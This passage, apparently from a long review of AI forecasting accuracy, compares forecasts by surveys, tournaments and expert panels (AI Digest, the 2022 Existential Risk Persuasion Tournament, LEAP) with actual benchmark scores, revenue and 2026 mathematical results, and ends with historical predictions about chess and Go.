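|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
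| Cybench (computer-security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one is OpenAI's figure for o3, a model it announced partway through the survey. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 percent after analyzing the survey, so the share of intervals in that row is probably based on the lower figure.

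These forecasts were much better than those in 2022. Two medians nearly matched the results, one was too high and two were too low. On average, 81 percent of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from calibrated forecasters, although only about a third of respondents gave a valid interval.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two large errors happened to offset each other. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best score was 2 percent. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score of 24 percent already exceeded it a year before the deadline. The other 275 answered after the announcement, and their median was about 10 points too high. They may have trusted OpenAI's figure too much, since Epoch AI, whose own tests settled the question,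 measured o3 at nearer 19 percent.

The median RE-Bench forecast may also have been less accurate than it looks. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody tested the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models of late 2025, which might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks.

Outdated starting figures made the two largest undershoots worse. The survey gave respondents 35 percent as the best score on Cybench, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same gain from the correct starting point, their median would have been 72 percent, still 10 points short. Some had also expected companies not to disclose high scores on a hacking test. The revenue question put the three AI companies' combined revenue at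 $4.7 billion, when it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct base, still short of the actual $30.4 billion.

OSWorld is harder to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so respondents were predicting scores on a somewhat different test. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than respondents expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks a well-known scenario of very rapid AI development, which also overestimated progress on this benchmark. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5 percent.

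The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. Respondents gave median chances of 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These forecasts implied about 1.5 increases, and Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, because even if they were accurate, all three increases would happen about one time in eight, assuming the events were independent. The weapons rating is also open to dispute. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues at first expected to declare that question ambiguous.

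Even some of the best forecasters tended to overestimate progress on benchmarks. Cotra, who came third, later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue. Three people at the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Each did worst, relative to other participants, on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

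### The 2026 round

The organizers repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This round has no score yet because the answers come due at the end of the year. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a betting market that copies one of the questions, also settles on figures for 31 December.

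Cotra's personal forecasts from the same month give an early indication of how the year has gone. One was for the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the best AI system completes about half the time. In January it was just under five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and that Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a recent acceleration. By early March Cotra thought even 24 hours was clearly too low. In August Planned Obsolescence estimated that AI was reaching its milestones for the year 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, so forecasters' good record on benchmarks in 2025 may not last, though this is one forecaster's interim count.

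### Money, practice and who takes part

Forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low in 2022 and slightly too low in 2025. Better incentives, more practice, or participants who understood AI better are plausible reasons for the improvement, but not necessarily the right ones.

Prize money is the least convincing explanation. The Hypermind and Metaculus forecasters could both win money, and the Samotsvety forecasters were paid more, yet all three groups underestimated benchmark scores. The AI Digest respondents, who competed for places on a leaderboard, did better. Larger prizes might still help, since $20 probably wouldn't pay for much research.

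There is a little more evidence that practice helps, because Steinhardt's forecasts were much better in 2022 than the informal expectations of 2021. But by then Minerva had sharply raised the top MATH score, so Steinhardt might have improved just by reading the news. The task was also easier in one respect, since a score that starts at 50 percent cannot rise sevenfold. Hypermind's forecasters had the same year of practice and still missed badly on MMLU.

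Self-selection surely affected the 2025 result, since half the group expected human-level machines by 2030, and such a group is unlikely to forecast slow progress on benchmarks. Yet the members who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. Steinhardt suspected that effort mattered as well as selection. The experts who had seemed so far behind in 2021 had mostly given their views in hallway conversations, whereas those who did well later had written out probabilities.

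The contests can't isolate the effect of money, because the participants, rewards, benchmarks and pace of AI progress all changed from one to the next. That would require asking similar people the same questions at the same time and paying a randomly chosen half of them for accuracy, which none of the three contests did. The closest thing to an experiment was the announcement of o3 in the middle of the AI Digest survey. Early and late respondents may have differed, but they had the same question and the same leaderboard, and the announcement seems to have moved the median forecast on FrontierMath by about 40 points.

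## Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

Hypermind, Metaculus and AI Digest each asked different people different questions, so their results can't show whether knowing AI or being good at forecasting helps more. The 2022 tournament that produced the Olympiad forecasts allows a better comparison, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions, over the same months and under the same rules.

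### Four months of forecasting and argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022, was mainly about disasters that might kill a large share of humanity by 2100, from causes such as AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so participants also answered dozens of shorter-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers rewarded participants for accuracy, for writing arguments that persuaded others, and for correctly predicting what others would forecast. The institute is testing whether the last two are early signs of who forecasts the distant future well.

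Participants made forecasts alone and then joined teams. Each team wrote up the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and whatever its members still disagreed about.

The tournament had 169 participants. In a post on its biological questions, the Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline forecasts with the same institute, reverses these numbers. That must be a mistake, because 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

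The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or had placed near the top of later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The organizers found the experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk. They warn that these experts don't represent their fields. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51 percent dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the announcement said the work was tiring. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback.

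### Four AI outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the outcomes below, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did on every one. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
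| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The percentages in the first three rows only make sense as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, because any exact score has almost no probability. If $F(y)$ is the probability a forecaster put on values up to the result $y$, that chance is $1 - F(y)$. Forecasters give a few percentiles, and the analyst interpolates between them. For MATH in 2024, the domain experts' median was 80 percent and their 95th percentile was 95 percent. On a straight line between those points, a result of 90 percent would fall at the 80th percentile, so the experts would have given a 20 percent chance to a score that high or higher.

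Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50 percent on this measure, with results landing above the median as often as below it. The averages in the table are well below 50 percent, but they cover only three benchmarks.

The benchmark figures alone average 30 percent for the experts and 12 percent for the superforecasters. If the three results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 12 percent or less about once in 120 tries, and 30 percent or less about once in eight. But a better language model tends to raise scores on all three. If the scores were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result, and a calibrated forecaster would average 12 percent or less about once in eight tries, and 30 percent or less about three times in ten. The true odds lie between these two cases, so the figures are fair evidence that the superforecasters were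 too slow and weak evidence that the experts were.

The Olympiad question doesn't really belong in the same average. It asked when AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. If the systems had failed that July, the question would still have been open, and the averages would have been 30 and 12 percent instead of 24.6 and 9.7. The forecasts were still far off, since the median domain expert had expected the medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

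Luck played some part in the timing of the gold medal. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder set might have delayed the medal, but probably only by about a year, since AI solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. That delay would have been small compared with the superforecasters' ten-year error.

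### What discussion did to the forecasts

The tournament began just as Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7 to 50 percent. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55 percent, so they thought the record was very unlikely to rise much further in the next two years. (Some may have submitted their forecasts before hearing of Minerva's result.) They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but not by enough. A Metaculus question by Barnett (2021) on the best MATH score before 2025 resolved at 94.8 percent.

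Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts of AI training costs less accurate. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought this far too low and expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. In a comment on Cotra's post, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs only a little. Teams had argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting spending, and that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models.

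The teams knew that earlier forecasts had been too slow. One argument for an early arrival of advanced AI that Hadshar collected from their write-ups is the "recent track record of ML research of reaching milestones faster than expected". Other participants noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years, and that many of these had failed to allow for the difficulties. Some also doubted that larger models would be enough without a new breakthrough. These objections were reasonable, but they concerned general intelligence more than exam scores, and a forecaster could have accepted all of them and still predicted a high score on MMLU.

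### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Participants in the same tournament expected far too much progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general caution about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
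| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The carbon-capture forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the error, because the industry is so small that a delay to one or two large plants could account for most of the miss. The hydrogen result is more reliable, and hydrogen actually cost more than twice what the experts expected.

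The superforecasters underestimated AI but overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture in the same tournament, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The results are weaker evidence about individual experts, because the domain experts on climate and on AI were different people.

In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology, or choose to study it, tend to expect more progress in it, while generalists expect less change. If so, trusting the more optimistic group would have worked for AI and failed for hydrogen, and no one in 2022 could have told from the forecasts alone where it would work.

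### Equal accuracy overall

Across all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the tournament's most and least accurate groups. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile. So participants did have forecasting skill, even though individually they failed to beat a rule that continued existing trends. The group median was more accurate than the typical participant.

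The experts' advantage on AI disappears in the overall comparison because AI was only one of several subjects, alongside bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that hardly changed, and forecasters need little specialist knowledge to do well on those.

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, but this is limited evidence for preferring their AI forecasts, because the outcomes are closely related and few AI specialists took part. Hadshar reports that nine domain experts and more than 30 superforecasters gave a date for an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass a long Turing test. Five domain experts answered another question, about artificial general intelligence. One or two people with unusual views can shift the median of a group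 that small. The experts had also volunteered for months of work, and those who stayed may have followed AI more closely than their colleagues.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The organizers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

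The experts were closer on AI benchmarks and worry more about AI, but the accuracy data don't show that their worry is better founded. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various long-range risks, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. A modest relationship could still exist, because with 38 questions, many of them easy, the accuracy scores contain enough luck to hide it.

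Participants who were worried about AI and those who weren't may also have differed little on the near-term questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the most worried participants made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If both groups expect much the same from the next two years, what happens in those years can't show which group is right. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, didn't bring the two groups materially closer.

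The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

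The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the domain experts 9 percent, though the experts' figure is the median of just five forecasts.

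## Expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament lasted four months, which gave participants little chance to see results and adjust. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks the same people new questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. The spring 2026 forecast that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 came from LEAP's eighth survey.

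*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by November 2025: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

### How the panel works

Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or roughly eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. Panelists see the exact resolution criteria and, where one exists, a recent measurement to start from. Even so, Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many people misread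 it.

When the answer is a quantity, panelists usually give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. A 75th percentile of 40 means a 75 percent chance that the result will be 40 or lower. The standard rule for scoring such an answer charges this penalty:

$$L_q(x,y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x\\ (1-q)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the percentile written as a fraction, $x$ is the forecast and $y$ is the result. For a 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the result is above the forecast and 0.25 for each point it is below. As with the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the number they believe. If the panelists are calibrated, about a quarter of results should land above their 75th percentiles and a quarter below their 25th.

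The medians hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three answers, pooled the curves, and split the variance of the pool into two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first part is the experts' own uncertainty, where $\sigma_i$ is the spread of expert $i$'s curve. The second is how far their averages $\mu_i$ lie from the group's average $\bar\mu$. Across all the questions, each part made up about half of the pooled variance. For the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the pooled standard deviation was 22 percentage points, which corresponds to about 16 points of uncertainty within a typical expert's forecast and 15 points of disagreement between experts.

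The panel is not a random sample. The institute had about 4,000 experts on its lists, and 280 of them completed a survey. Invited experts could recommend colleagues, which presumably explains most of the other 59 participants. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of those who took part. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited and 8 percent of participants. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how closely people had been following AI that year.

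Some LEAP questions can't be checked against anything outside the panel. In one, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and predict what share of the panel will pick each description in 2030. The experts' average prediction for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance. It changed the wording after readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since someone could be almost certain that exactly 23 percent of panelists would pick rapid progress.

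### Forecasts and results

The institute had apparently not published an accuracy report on LEAP by early December 2026, so the results below come from its survey reports, Todd's October review, and news of the mathematical proofs.

| Question | Experts' forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
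| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Two solved, in September and November 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | About 4% at the end of 2025, 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

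Like any interim count, the table probably exaggerates the panel's errors, because most LEAP questions have deadlines in 2027 or later. For instance, the panel expects AI to use 7 percent of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1 percent, and nobody will know for years whether that forecast is too high. The two benchmark forecasts for 2030 can already be judged, because AI has matched or passed them.

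FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. In the summer of 2025, panelists predicted that AI would score 75 percent in 2030, and it passed that score in little more than a year. Only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more for 2030, so the score in September 2026 was already above the median 2030 forecasts of roughly three-quarters of them. Although most of the experts forecast too low, this is only one benchmark.

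The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, look nearly as bad, though a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set had just 15 problems. When the survey went out, the top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five.

Out of 15 problems, the median expert expected AI to solve about two by the end of 2026 and five by the end of 2030. One extra problem moves the score by almost seven points, and a model that solves five might have a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. A record also partly reflects luck, because it is the best of many attempts. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the 33 percent as five years of progress in a few weeks. But the forecast was still too low, because experts were asked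 to predict the record, and a small test attempted by many models is likely to produce high records. Todd gives a best score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The site changes its problems over time, so the two scores may come from different sets.

### Out-of-date starting points

Like Cotra's forecasts, the software-task question uses the time horizon measured by the research group METR, but it requires 80 percent success instead of 50, which makes the horizon shorter.

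When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts had expected the record to slightly more than double in eight months, and nearly all of that rise came within three weeks.

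The experts' starting figure was low because METR had not yet measured one of the strongest models, so they may not have misjudged how fast AI would improve from April onward. Their longer forecast is harder to explain this way. The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, but going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 more doublings, so the forecast implies a sharp slowdown after 2026.

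A poor starting figure also affected the question about work hours. Panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2 percent of US work hours in late 2024. Most expected about 4 percent at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the figure was 5.7 percent. But the paper behind the 2 percent estimate was later revised, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1 percent for late 2024. If the 5.7 percent is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by about 40 percent, so the panel overestimated growth by expecting the share to double, even though its forecast of the level was too low. This is uncertain, because 4.1 percent is the midpoint of a range from 1.6 to 6.6 percent, which includes the 2025 figure.

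In an extreme case, experts expected AI to reach a particular score on a virology test only in later years, although existing models had already reached it. They were taking part in a study of biosecurity risks from language models, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025. Their forecast was too late because they were wrong about the present, and better judgment about the rate of progress would not have prevented the error. A biologist who doesn't follow new models could easily make it, as could an AI researcher who doesn't follow virology tests.

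### Two Millennium problems

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium problems. The median forecasts were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but that individual experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

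A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures passes 50 percent in about 2037, roughly 17 years earlier than the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted. However, LEAP's question was easier to satisfy because help from AI also counted.

On 8 September 2026, about a year after LEAP asked, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. The problem is whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a written proof that it can, and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In the proof, a smooth force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex spirals inward, shrinking and spinning faster until the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, poses the problem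 in four versions, and the proof settles the two that amount to disproving smoothness.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

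Todd wrote in October that the result was not yet formally validated. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the Lean check was complete, so Todd can only have meant recognition by mathematicians and the prize committee. A separate dispute is about credit and data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on their sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

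Then on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) confirms the date. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, and a computer has checked this proof too. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

The forecasts look very low, but whether LEAP will count them as wrong depends on its criteria. One respondent noted that AI's contribution must be "likely not producible without AI". The Navier–Stokes proof should meet that standard because AI agents produced it, and the Riemann proof probably does too. The requirement for recognition is harder to meet. Many panelists who gave low probabilities cited the Clay institute's prize rules, which they thought made a yes resolution by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible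 however good AI became.

Those rules are slow by design. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must broadly accept it. The Clay institute awarded the only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman put the proof online. The institute has also said that a computer check of the Riemann proof is not enough by itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof first. OpenAI will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

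The panel's score depends heavily on how the question is read. If a correct solution is enough, the 10 percent forecast for 2027 gets a Brier penalty of 0.81. If the question requires a prize, the same forecast gets 0.01, because nobody can win one by the end of 2027. Panelists who read the question the second way may have been quite optimistic about AI in mathematics and still have given a low number. The 10 percent is therefore a poor measure of what they thought AI could do, and so, to a lesser degree, is the 20 percent for 2030.

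At face value, the forecast was too low, but by less than the table suggests. A 10 percent chance over a little more than two years is equivalent to a 4 to 5 percent chance in the first year, and events that unlikely do happen. The second solution ten weeks later is weaker additional evidence than it seems, because the same improvement in AI made both solutions possible. The result is stronger evidence when considered with FrontierMath, where the panel made the same kind of error and the resolution was not in doubt.

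### Revenue and the wider economy

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, as in the AI Digest survey for 2025. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

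But Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, looked too high by October.

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd it hasn't had them. They deserve some credit for this, because others were loudly predicting mass unemployment. But forecasts that a large economy will change little are usually right, and some forecasters may have predicted small effects only because they wrongly expected AI to be weak. So far, AI has performed strongly on tests while the economy has stayed fairly normal, a combination that neither enthusiasts nor skeptics generally predicted.

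### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd's review ranks groups of forecasters by how well they anticipated the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that whatever these leaders said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months.

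Todd's review covers LEAP, a group Todd joined in August 2025, and also scores some of Todd's own forecasts. Two of these, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. Three fell within Todd's ranges, but two of those, on revenue and the length of software tasks, are for the end of 2026, so in October they were only on track. Todd is frank about the misses but also chose which forecasts to discuss, and a review that focuses on the year's most striking results tends to favor whoever expected the most progress.

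The praise for company leaders rests on the weakest evidence. They didn't answer LEAP's questions, and most of their predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. One prediction that can be checked fits Todd's rule. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". The solution came after 20 months, though from OpenAI. The leaders' boldest prediction, which Murphy and colleagues summarize as human-level or superhuman AI at some point between 2026 and 2029, is still open. If it fails, the leaders will have been far too optimistic about their most important forecast.

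*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gave numbers. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in its forecast, and in July it raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a development forecast to take a year would take 16 months. The project was grading its own work, and its averages depend on how it groups the predictions, but this error is much smaller than the panel's on FrontierMath.

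LEAP's data only partly support Todd's low ranking of superforecasters. In the first three surveys, the superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. There were exceptions, such as their forecast that drugs discovered with AI would bring in 45 percent of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25 percent. By spring 2026, the superforecasters predicted slightly more progress than the experts on METR's measure for the end of the year, and expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

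The superforecasters had also changed their minds more. In both the first and eighth surveys, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. So the large gap from the 2022 tournament had mostly closed by 2026, and a ranking based on older forecasts may no longer apply.

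The public's figure rose much less, from 7.18 to 7.25. The public had expected a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, while the experts had expected 75 percent.

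## Published predictions about games, vision, cars and robots

The researcher surveys go back only to 2016, and AI has advanced quickly for most of the time since. Dated public statements go back to the 1950s, when forecasters more often expected too much. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem (published with Allen Newell in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*). IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. How late the theorem came depends on what counts as important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a long-open question in algebra, in 1996, but few people would rank that with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026.

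In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

In his memo for MIT's 1966 Summer Vision Project, Seymour Papert asked students to build "a significant part of a visual system", starting with a program that could pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. By the end of August, the program was supposed to name objects by matching them against a list. This goal was decades too optimistic for everyday objects in ordinary scenes, though it was more modest than the project's reputation as a plan to solve computer vision in one summer.

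In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked beyond famous examples to 257 statements about AI from 1950 to 2012, collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year and found that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

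Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace checked the data in 2016 and found no column for expertise. They had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert judgment or on something else, such as a model, and they accepted the correction. The cluster of predictions at around 20 years did not depend on that column, and it suggests that many forecasters pick a comfortable distance from the present. Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern, called Platt's law, in which people always put transformative AI about 30 years away.

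### Go and other games

Predictions about when computers would master the board game Go were too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. His program had just beaten a professional with a four-stone head start, and he guessed ten years.

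In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016, less than two years after Coulom's forecast, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Lee had studied the games against Fan and expected to lose one game at most, but AlphaGo had improved a lot in the five months between the matches.

Coulom's estimate was reasonable if the field remained a few academics and hobbyists writing programs. But DeepMind brought a large research team, and the version that played Fan ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. A specialist in Go programs had no particular reason to expect a rich company to take an interest.

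Other games also needed only software but took longer than expected. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds within three years. It had not done so seven years later, and Alexander found that this was the only one of the 32 milestones to fall outside the researchers' 90 percent range. Respondents in 2022 again expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task. Few laboratories had much reason to work on the game, so the 2016 forecast may have been more accurate about what was feasible than it looks.

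### Reading scans and replacing radiologists

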